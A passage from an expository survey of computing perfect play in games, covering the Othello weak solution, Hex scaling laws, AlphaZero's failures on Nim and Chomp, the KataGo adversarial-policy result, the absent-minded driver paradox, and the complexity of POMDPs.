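To check these predictions, Takizawa followed the games another 14 moves and listed the positions with 36 empty squares that mattered for the result. Edax then searched each one to the end of the game. When an estimate was wrong, the listing program ran again with the corrected value and produced more positions to check, until none were left. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions this way and searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in total. At the speed he reports, the search would take a single 3-gigahertz core about 1,300 years.

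Takizawa describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. The player looks up its moves while more than 36 squares are empty, but after that Edax has to search during the game, which takes a lot of computation in some positions. The player never loses, but Takizawa doesn't guarantee that it will take advantage of a blunder.

The claim still appears to rest on this one computation. Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an article in a Japanese computing magazine, warned that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed or replicated. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a forum thread that the user ernest opened in 2023, one reader worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might have left holes in the proof. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it. He explained that the main change affects only the early, shallow passes of a search, while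 the final pass, which establishes the result, works as before. Both versions solved all 37 test positions with almost the same amount of work. Another reader doubted that the change made the search faster, but speed does not affect whether the proof is correct.

Delorme's approval resolves the specific worry about the engine, but it isn't a check of the 1.5 billion results. Takizawa has published the code and the raw output, so others could check those results, and most of the computation used memory that detects and corrects errors.

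A later paper, *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024), defines a degree of solution between weak and strong. A *semi-strong* solution covers every position that can arise as long as at least one player makes no mistakes, so it shows how to punish any mistake by the other. In the best case, finding one takes more computation than alpha-beta search by a factor of only about the number of moves in the game. Takizawa found such a solution for Othello on a 6×6 board, where an attempt to list every reachable position ran out of storage after four trillion. In Connect Four, a semi-strong solution needed thousands of times fewer positions than a strong one when the search was given known values in advance so that it could try the best moves first.

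### Training a learner to perfect play in Hex

The methods so far calculate with the rules, and only those for poker involve learning. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much compute a program needs to reach perfect play when it starts with random moves and learns from its own games. Jones chose Hex because its rules are simple and its difficulty grows smoothly with the size of the board.

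The learners used AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program builds a small tree of possible continuations, mostly extending lines that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. If a line stops before the end of the game, the program uses the network's estimate of who will win in place of the result. The search then produces move probabilities that are usually better than the network's own.

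After many games, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those from the search and its estimates are closer to the actual results. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 60%, but the search finds a reply that cuts the chain and lowers the probability to 10%. After enough training on such positions, the network gives the move a low probability at once, and the next search can examine other moves. If the tree were large enough to hold the whole game, the search could do backward induction and wouldn't need the network. A small tree doesn't guarantee perfect play, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem doesn't provide that guarantee either, because the network has no separate entry for each position.

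Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each snapshot play 1,024 games against each of the others, half of them as Black. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

The results of these games gave each snapshot an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so Jones needed a fixed reference point and used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Perfect play is rated 0, and weaker play has a negative rating. On the 9×9 board, random play is rated about −2,000.

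For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating achieved with each amount of training compute. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, then rises by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute until it levels off at perfect play. On the rising part, an agent trained with twice as much compute as its opponent wins about two-thirds of its games. The curve has no sudden jumps that might suggest a key insight.

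Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. On the 9×9 board, the fastest agent reached perfect play in a little under three hours on one graphics card. A network with about 500,000 parameters was enough.

Elo ratings assume that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. To check that such cycles hadn't distorted the results, Jones also rated every agent by 64,000 games against a single top agent. These ratings were noisier, but Jones judged the overall pattern to be similar. However, the numbers fitted to them imply a factor of 9.6 per board step instead of 7, which greatly changes predictions for bigger boards.

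The two middle columns of the table below give the results of Jones's two fitted formulas for each board size. The 11×11 row is an extrapolation, since Jones trained nothing larger than 9×9. The last column counts all the ways to leave each cell empty or fill it with a black or white stone, including arrangements that cannot occur in play.

| Board | Operations for perfect play, main fit | Operations, second fit | Ways to fill the board |
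|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁴ |
| 5×5 | 7 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 7×7 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²³ |
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10³⁸ |
| 11×11 (extrapolated) | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁵⁷ |

On the main fit, 11×11 would take about 49 times as much compute as 9×9, so three hours on one card would become about six days. On the second fit, it would take about 93 times as much, or between eleven and twelve days. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and that the card does the same amount of work per hour. Jones tested such predictions by fitting the formula to smaller boards and comparing it with the results on larger ones. The error shrank quickly as more boards were included in the fit. MoHex doesn't play perfectly on boards larger than 9×9, so a match against it couldn't confirm that an agent plays perfectly there.

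Learning is a wasteful way to find perfect play on a 3×3 board, because training takes millions of operations for every way of filling the board. On a 7×7 board, there are hundreds of millions of times more ways to fill the board than training operations. An agent trained on this board can't have visited most positions, so it must be choosing well in positions it has never seen.

Jones also varied the amount of search during play. All the ratings above used a tree of 64 positions per move, and a larger tree made the same network stronger. With ten times more training, an agent could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a tree of a single position. Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

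### What an even match with a perfect player shows

Jones's claim that the best agents reached perfect play rests on 128-game matches against MoHex, which ended even. Jones left out the usual rule that offsets the first player's advantage and had the two sides alternate as Black, the first player. With perfect play Black always wins, so an agent can win at most half its games against MoHex. An even score therefore means that the agent won every game as Black, or nearly every one.

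This is good evidence that the agent can win from the opening against the replies MoHex chose, but it doesn't rule out mistakes. Only the 64 games as Black test the agent, because White loses to perfect play whatever it does. An agent that won all 64 could still lose about one such game in 22 in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. MoHex also isn't designed to find the replies that this agent handles worst. Bowling and colleagues' exploitability calculation finds such replies in poker, and a Hex agent would need a similar check against every reply before anyone could call it proven.

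The toy board has a position that such a match would never reach. Suppose an agent always wins as Black by opening at B, but doesn't know that White must answer A with C. A perfect opponent never opens at A, so the agent would draw every match and nobody would notice this gap in its knowledge.

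## Nim, chess and Go: perfect play exists but self-play misses it

To find the gaps in an agent's play, researchers need a game where they can work out the best move in every position. Nim is suitable because a few lines of arithmetic solve it completely. Agents that learn Nim by self-play still fail to find that solution, even on a board with 49 counters.

Nim is played with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

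### How the nim-sum solves the game

To find the *nim-sum* of a position, write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 in each column where the count is odd and a 0 in the others. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
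| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is binary 1001, or 9. Whenever the nim-sum isn't 0, the player to move can force a win by bringing it to 0. Here the only move that does this is to take the whole heap of nine, which leaves an even number of 1s in every column.

The rule works because any move from a nim-sum of 0 changes at least one binary digit of one heap, which makes a column odd. From any other nim-sum, some move makes every column even. The player finds it by picking a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost flip turns a 1 into a 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. The empty board has a nim-sum of 0, so a player who leaves 0 after every turn eventually takes the last counter.

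With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, every column has two 1s, so the player to move loses against correct play. If she takes the whole heap of three, for example, her opponent takes one counter from the heap of two. That leaves 1, 1, 4 and 4, and the opponent can then copy each of her moves in the matching heap.

### What happened as the heaps increased

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained agents on Nim boards of five, six and seven heaps, with 1 counter in the first heap, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and so on. They wrote their own version of AlphaZero, the combination of network and tree search that matched a perfect player in Hex. Their network was an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Its policy output gave the move probabilities, and its value output gave the expected winner. The search ran 50 simulations per move on five heaps,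 60 on six and 100 on seven.

On five heaps, the policy's most probable move was a winning one much more often than a random move would have been. On seven heaps, the policy was barely better than random. The value network also got worse, as the third column shows. The last column gives the score a network would get by rating every position as a win for the player to move, calculated by counting the positions with a nim-sum of 0.

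| Heaps | Positions | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions have a nim-sum of 0, so always answering "win" would be right 90% of the time. The network's 90% on five heaps therefore doesn't show that it could tell winning positions from losing ones. On the larger boards, Zhou and Riis tested 10,000 randomly sampled positions. If they sampled evenly from all possible positions, the network did much worse than always answering "win". Self-play could easily produce such a network, because the winner and the loser of each game make about the same number of moves. About half the positions in the training data are therefore labeled "win", although nearly all the positions on the board are wins.

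The policy results and individual positions are better evidence. In the five-heap opening, the network assigned the winning move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight.

A long search didn't correct this mistake. When the search chooses which move to try next, it adds a bonus to each move's average result so far. The bonus is proportional to the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search tries it. The winning move's probability was so low that the search tried it in only about nine of 4.2 million simulations. The value network had correctly rated taking eight counters as almost certainly losing, so the mistake didn't come from its evaluation of that move.

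Search did correct the network's mistake in a six-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10. The network gave its highest probability to a losing move, but that probability was only 47.4%, which left more for the other moves. The winning move, taking all ten counters from the largest heap, received 54% of the simulations in a search of 65,536 and 99% in a search of 4.2 million.

In the seven-heap opening, the policy network spread its probabilities almost evenly over the 49 legal moves, and the value network rated every resulting position as close to even. The nim-sum is 15, and three moves bring it to 0: taking three counters from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven, or eleven from the heap of thirteen. (Zhou and Riis list the first as taking seven from the heap of nine, but that does not bring the nim-sum to 0.) After 4.2 million simulations, the winning moves in the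 two largest heaps had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, compared with about 2% each under an even split.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call an agent a *champion* if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard opening position, and an *expert* if it chooses an optimal move in every position reachable through legal play. The two levels resemble the weak and strong solutions of a game.

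Their clearest example is a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of two. After that, every heap holds one counter and neither player has a real choice, so an agent can become a champion by learning a single move.

Suppose instead that some of the single counters are gone but the heap of two remains. The winning move is to take both counters from the heap of two if the number of single counters left is even, and to take one if it is odd. An expert needs to know which case applies in every such position, while a champion never reaches these positions.

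To measure progress towards champion play, Zhou and Riis gave each agent an Elo rating from games against its own earlier versions. The ratings rose quickly on five heaps and slowly on six, then stalled on seven after about 420 rounds of training. An agent whose rating rises is beating its earlier versions more often, but it may still not be a champion, because the definition of a champion covers every opponent, including one that knows the nim-sum. Testing the agents against a nim-sum player would have been better and would have taken almost no extra work.

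### Why parity gives no partial credit

Each column of the nim-sum depends on *parity*, whether its number of 1s is odd or even. Suppose a column has ten digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Somebody who knows nine of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity. A network that ignores just one of the ten heaps therefore predicts no better than one that ignores the whole board. Training usually improves a network through many small changes that each reduce its errors a little, but learning only part of the parity rule doesn't reduce them at all.

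In chess, unlike in Nim, you can often roughly judge a position from part of the board. If you cover one corner and White is a queen ahead on the rest, White is probably still winning. Zhou and Riis argue that this difference lets AlphaZero improve gradually in chess and Go, because a rough judgment helps the search, which then produces better training examples for the network.

On real Nim boards, a network can learn to judge some positions without learning parity. On the five-heap board, only the last heap can have a 1 in the eights column, so any position with eight or nine counters in that heap is a win whatever the other heaps hold. This shortcut doesn't help in the other 80% of positions.

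Self-play also produces wrong labels. The learner marks every position in a game with the final result, so a late blunder can mislabel earlier positions. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, illustrates how small errors accumulate. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of flipping a result, the final result is right only 68% of the time. This isn't a forecast for real games, because a blunder in Nim doesn't always flip the winner. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier experiments, in which a modest share of wrong labels made a network's parity predictions no better than guessing.

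### Testing the diagnosis

Zhou and Riis blame the network, which they say has inherent trouble representing parity. This could mean that no network of practical size can represent the solution, or only that training doesn't find it.

A network can represent perfect play on small Nim boards. In principle, it can store a separate entry for every position, but computing the nim-sum takes far less space. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of a Nim network from the rules, without any training. An exhaustive check showed that the network played optimally in every position.

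Riis proves that one restricted class of networks cannot keep playing Nim perfectly as boards grow if network size grows only polynomially. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and a bounded number of active inputs is always enough to switch a unit on. Any such network that played every Nim position correctly could also determine the parity of arbitrarily many digits, as the example of a heap of two among single counters shows. A classic result in circuit theory rules this out for networks of this kind at polynomial size.

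The theorem doesn't explain the failure on seven heaps. It concerns what happens as boards grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to any one board. It also doesn't cover the LSTM that Zhou and Riis used, because an LSTM takes more steps on longer inputs. In principle, such a network could keep a running nim-sum. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the running totals would be 1, 2, 7, 0 and 9. Riis describes a simple network that does this but reports no attempt to train one.

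To separate the effect of the network from that of the training signal, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table on the five-heap board and kept the rest of the training the same. The table's policy reached 80% accuracy, about twice the network's, so self-play had produced useful information that the network did not learn. But the table was still wrong about a fifth of the time, so the errors didn't all come from the network.

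The second control is weaker because it removed parity but also made almost everything else about the game easier. In this version of Nim, one player may take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. The network learned the best policy within ten rounds of training, but that policy is always to take a single counter, which makes each player's supply last as long as possible.

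The amount of experience could also matter. The seven-heap board has 168 times as many positions as the five-heap board, but random games on it last about 16 moves instead of 10, so the same number of games covers a much smaller share of its positions. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't search widely over network designs and training settings. They also point out that their network had to learn that the order of the heaps doesn't matter, which a different design could have built in.

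### Attempts to fix the learner

Riis tested the training signal more directly, using a million examples labelled with all the winning moves on a board with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time. Guessing the nim-sum at random would succeed about one time in 15, or 7%, so correct labels made almost no difference for this small network.

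A network that was also given the previous position did far better. In every example, the previous position had a nim-sum of 0 and the opponent had then changed one heap, so the network could compute the new nim-sum from the change to that heap alone. Suppose the heaps were 3, 5 and 6, and the opponent reduced the 5 to a 4. In binary, only the ones digit changed, so the reply has to change only the ones digit of a heap, and reducing the 3 to a 2 does this.

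After 23 passes through the training data, the network was right 54% of the time, and almost all its mistakes were in the last binary digit. After 178 passes, it was right on all but two of 100,000 test positions. These results come from one training run. The method works only if the agent has already brought the nim-sum to 0, so it doesn't help the agent find a winning first move.

Riis also tried extracting the nim-sum from simulated games. If both players always take one counter, the first player makes the last move exactly when the total number of counters is odd, which gives the ones digit of the nim-sum. Three other fixed ways of playing give the information needed for the other digits of a four-digit nim-sum. After being trained to imitate all four ways of playing, a network correctly classified 2,000 test positions as winning or losing. With only the one-counter game, it missed 46%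 of the winning positions. Here too, a person who knew the solution designed the policies that the network copied, and whether self-play could find them is an open question.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested AlphaZero independently on Chomp and Connect Four. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square on a shared rectangular board and removing it with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. Like Nim, Chomp is *impartial*, meaning both players have the same moves available. Every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size, and the player to move loses exactly when that size is 0. A solver can calculate this size for every position on the boards in the study.

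Kong and colleagues also tried two changes to the method. One gave the network a few recent positions as well as the current one, and the other added a solver's best moves to the training targets. For each entry, the table gives the share of moves in 60 self-play games that agreed with the solver.

| Game | Plain AlphaZero | With recent positions | With solver's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 48% | 95% |
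| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 46% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 79% | not tested | 85% |

On both the 9×10 and 10×11 Chomp boards, plain AlphaZero made its first mistake on the opening move of every game. The number of positions can't be the main obstacle, because the smaller board has only about 92,000 and the larger about 353,000. On square boards, the same program matched the solver on every winning turn. Square boards have an easy strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other arm.

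Showing recent positions didn't help in Chomp. It works in Nim because the heap that changed has a simple relation to the nim-sum, but Chomp has no comparable rule for working out a move's effect from the board. Training on the solver's answers helped much more, so a better training signal can remove most of the errors in Chomp. However, this requires a solver, which already provides perfect play.

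The 10×11 agent that learned from the solver also shows the difference between a champion and an expert. It made no mistakes in its 60 games from the opening, but when Kong and colleagues tested it on 35 positions reached by random moves, it chose wrongly in six.

Connect Four isn't impartial, yet neither plain AlphaZero nor the version with the solver's answers played a single perfect game of it. Some of their mistakes may be harmless, because the solver's scores favour faster wins, so a slower winning move may count as an error. But the plain agent also made moves that turned winning positions into draws or losses. Self-play can therefore miss perfect play even in a game without a parity rule.

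Networks have enough capacity for boards this small. The Chomp results suggest that self-play gives them poor examples, and the failure on 20 heaps with correct labels suggests that the usual network designs make some rules hard to learn even from good examples.

### Chess: small islands of certainty

Nobody has a formula for perfect play in chess, so checking a program against it requires stored results. An *endgame tablebase* lists the value of every position with a small number of pieces. Programmers calculate these values backwards from checkmate, and a program can then play the positions perfectly by looking up each move. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that developers had built tablebases for seven pieces, out of the 32 that start a game, and that these took up more than 100 terabytes.

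Even these endgames are hard to compress into a small network. Garrido Merchán tested networks with hand-set weights on two chess endgames, using complete tables to check them. The networks found an immediate checkmate in 84.9% and 100% of cases, but succeeded in only 0.57% and 9.13% of full games against an opponent that resisted. The only exact networks built for these endgames contained one entry for every position, whereas in Nim one short rule covers every position.

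In positions with more pieces, researchers can still identify a program's mistakes when there is a proven forced win. Zhou and Riis examined a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, didn't find the winning line after more than a million search steps. A traditional chess program, which uses alpha-beta search, would typically find it almost at once.

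In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Leela Chess Zero a puzzle with a longer forced checkmate. Leela analysed 60 million positions and missed it. It spent 92.5% of the search on one capture and only 7.4% on the check that starts the winning line. The winning side has to sacrifice a piece while already behind in material, so the line looks bad until the search reaches its end.

Both positions were chosen because they are difficult, so we can't use them to estimate how often the program errs in ordinary games. Search also corrects many of the network's errors. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim and has only one winning pawn move. The network gave that move a probability of 20.7% and a losing pawn move 50.4%, but the search switched to the winning move after three steps.

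### Go: a superhuman program that loses almost every game

Go has no tablebase for finding errors in the middle of a full-sized game, but an opponent trained to exploit a program can expose them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays at a superhuman level.

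The opponents win by leading KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well. The same attack beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness isn't limited to KataGo. Human experts also learned the attack and could consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

These results limit how close KataGo could have been to perfect play. Under scoring rules that prevent draws, one colour has a winning strategy in Go, so a perfect player that takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games against anybody. KataGo won less than 3% of its games against these opponents, which is at least 47 percentage points below that guarantee if the colours were evenly split. This gap is the same idea as exploitability in poker, but a trained opponent gives only a minimum, because a better one might win more often.

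Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the core weakness. A program can learn to counter the attacks in its training games without learning the general rule that would defeat every variation. The Nim agents similarly handled the opening on five and six heaps but failed in other positions on the same boards.

### What superhuman strength measures

A program is superhuman if it beats the best human players, usually from the normal opening position. To do this, it has to avoid the mistakes that strong players know how to punish. That rules out much bad play, and in Hex steady gains in strength did lead to an even score against a perfect player. But even the best human players make mistakes, and they may be far from perfect.

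Ratings also average over the opponents and positions a program meets, so KataGo's weakness had almost no effect on its rating until somebody trained an opponent to look for it. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis drew a similar lesson from Nim, saying that impressive performance alone "is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

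A program that plays ordinary opponents from the usual opening may rarely reach the positions it misplays, so its remaining errors may matter little. But an opponent that can practise against the program will steer the game towards those positions, and the program's record against other opponents is then a poor predictor of its chances.

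## The forgetful driver: the best policy for a limited agent

On small Nim boards, self-play doesn't find the perfect policy, though a network could hold it. A forgetful driver knows the perfect policy but can't carry it out. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home at night. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit (a payoff of 4). The first exit leads into a disastrous area (0). If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night in a motel (1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

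A driver with memory passes the first exit, takes the second and earns 4. One bit of memory would be enough, but Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow the driver any device for keeping track, so he has to follow the same rule at both exits. If he always exits he earns 0, and if he always drives on he reaches the motel and earns 1, so his best fixed choice is to drive on.

He can do better by choosing at random. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit he reaches. He gets home with probability p(1 − p), by driving on once and then exiting, and he reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is

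4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The average payoff there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, compared with 1.25 for tossing a fair coin. No other policy open to him has a higher average, even though he gets home on only two trips in nine and ends up in the disastrous area on three.

The driver needs a fresh random choice at each exit. If he tossed one coin in the bar and followed the result at every exit, he would end up with either a plan worth 0 or a plan worth 1, so his expected payoff could not exceed 1.

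Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with showing in 1957 that random choice can beat every fixed rule only if the agent can face the same situation twice in one run without noticing. In any other problem, the probability of a given choice appears at most once in the formula for each outcome's probability. The average payoff is then a straight-line function of that probability, so it is highest at 0 or 1. The driver's p appears twice, which produces the p² term and puts the peak between 0 and 1.

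A driver who has to leave at the 17th exit can be in the same position even if he remembers every intersection perfectly, because he may still be unable to work out which one he has reached. Isbell's version concerned an organisation whose members have the same interests but act at different times. If head office can't communicate with them separately, or has to keep its instructions simple, they all follow the same rule, as the driver does at his two exits.

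### Second thoughts at the exit

Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he carries it out. Suppose he planned to drive past every exit. When he reaches an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now is worth half of 4, or 2, while his plan is worth only 1.

The random plan has the same problem. Over many trips, the driver reaches the first exit every time and the second exit two-thirds of the time, so the probability that any exit he reaches is the first is 0.6. If he keeps that probability fixed and chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, the best value is 1/3 instead of 2/3. But a driver who always used 1/3 would earn only 1 on average, which is less than he would earn with 2/3.

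In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry reply that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and at the exit, but that these don't conflict. The plan he made in the bar is still best when he reaches an exit, if he treats the choice in front of him as the only one he can change now and expects to follow the plan at the other exit.

- If he exits, he earns 4 when this is the second exit, so exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
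- If he drives on at the first exit, he then exits at the second with probability 1/3 and reaches the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he drives on at the second exit, he earns 1. Driving on is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two choices are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The calculation that gave 1/3 let him change his behavior at both exits but kept the 0.6 fixed, even though the 0.6 depends on how he behaves at the first exit.

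*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to forgetful agents in general. A policy passes if the agent can never gain by departing from it just once. Every optimal policy passes, but so do some bad ones. Suppose an agent has to press a left or a right button twice and can't remember whether it has already pressed one. Two lefts earn 1, two rights earn 2, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent always presses left, switching to right for just one press lowers its reward from 1 to 0, so "always left" passes the test even though it earns half as much as "always right".

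### Two rooms that look alike

The driver's trip ends after two exits at most, but the same difficulty arises in tasks that never end. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example that amounts to two identical-looking rooms, each with buttons A and B. In the first room, A earns a reward and moves the agent to the other room, while B brings an equal penalty and leaves the agent where it is. In the second room, the buttons' effects are swapped.

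Set the reward at 1, the penalty at −1 and the discount factor at 0.9. The values are then as follows.

| Policy | Starting in the first room | Starting in the second room |
|---|---|---|
| Press the good button (needs to see the room) | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate, beginning with A (needs one bit of memory) | 10 | 8 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | −8 | −10 |
| Always B | −10 | −8 |

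An agent that always presses A earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 on every later step. An agent that flips a coin breaks even on average, and one that alternates its actions does almost as well as one that can see which room it is in. The gaps between these agents grow in proportion to the reward, so Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce how much an agent earns by an arbitrarily large amount.

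As with the vacuum cleaner that had no battery sensor, the best memoryless policy depends on where the agent starts. An agent that starts in the first room does best by pressing A about 52.8% of the time, which earns 0.028, while one that starts in the second should press B that often. Singh and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the agent should always take action A in one hidden state and always take B in another that looks the same.

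They recommend judging such policies by average reward per step, without discounting. This average doesn't depend on the starting state as long as the agent keeps visiting all the states, and by this measure the fair coin is the best memoryless policy for the two rooms. They admit that their definition of "optimal" is somewhat arbitrary, because the only reason to rule out memory is to save computation.

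Q-learning goes badly wrong here, as it did when two cells of the corridor shared a row of the table. Singh and colleagues prove that the table still converges if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, but that policy can determine which button looks better. Suppose the agent presses A 60% of the time while learning. It leaves the first room sooner than the second and spends 60% of its time in the second, so A earns −0.2 on average and B earns 0.2. The table settles at a value of 2 for B and 1.6 for A. If the agent then follows the table and always presses B, it earns −8 or −10. If it had pressed B more often while exploring, the table would have favored A, and always pressing A would also have earned −8 or −10.

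### Searching for the best limited policy

Researchers call a problem like the two rooms a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The state still determines the probabilities of what happens next, but the agent receives only an observation that may fit several states. An agent with enough memory can keep a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given everything it has seen and done. In the two rooms, such an agent can work out which room it is in from the reward for a single press and play perfectly from then on.

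In larger problems the beliefs become hard to handle. Finding an optimal policy for a task with a fixed number of rounds is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) cites this result from work published in 1987.

Tasks without an end are harder still. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a POMDP has a policy that meets a given target, however fast the computer. This holds for discounted, total and average reward.

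With discounting, though, an agent can still get as close to the best value as it likes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 rounds adds at most 0.01. A computer could in principle compare every plan for those 66 rounds and find a policy within 0.01 of the best. It could then repeat this for a smaller gap. What it can't always do is tell whether the best value reaches a target of, say, exactly 7, because the estimates may keep closing in on 7 without settling the matter. (Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximation only for undiscounted objectives, where this argument fails.)

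Giving the agent less memory may seem to make the search easier, because it leaves fewer policies to compare. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, collected the known results on how hard this search is and added results for random policies. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast general method for solving it would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

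| What the policy can use | Fixed choices | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Easy: try each action in turn | NP-hard |
| The latest observation | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A limited number of memory states | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The entry for a random policy that uses nothing is surprising, because that agent only has to choose one set of probabilities and stick to it. Vlassis and colleagues prove the result by building a well-known NP-hard problem into the rewards. Imagine that the agent names one person from a group at every step, and receives a penalty of 1 if that person is the last one named or a friend of theirs. The agent can't remember whom it named, so the best it can do is find the largest set of people who are all strangers to one another and choose evenly among them. With five people in a ring, each friends with both neighbors, naming all five equally often gives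 an average penalty of 3/5 per step, while naming two who aren't neighbors gives 1/2. The lowest possible average penalty is always 1 divided by the size of the largest set of strangers, so anyone who can find the best probabilities can also find that size, and so solve the NP-hard problem.

The best random policy may be harder to find than the table suggests. Vlassis and colleagues also show that finding it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. Nobody has proved how many decimal places that comparison might need.

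In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (1999), Nicolas Meuleau and colleagues hoped to avoid beliefs by searching among policies with a set number of memory states, but they concluded that this search was NP-hard.

The hardness results concern guarantees for every case, so a method can still find good solutions to particular problems. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a method that searches memoryless policies by solving a series of optimisation problems. On 60% of a large set of test problems, its policies came within 20% of the best value for an agent with full memory.

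Their own method improves a memoryless policy one round at a time. In an ordinary MDP, policy iteration can revise every state at once. Here, a new action in round 3 changes which hidden states are likely behind an observation in round 8, so the best action in round 8 may change too. After revising each round, the method updates the affected probabilities and values before moving to the next, sweeping forward and then backward through the task. No revision lowers the average reward. The method stops when no change to a single round can improve the policy, but that policy may still be far from the best, as the two-button example shows.

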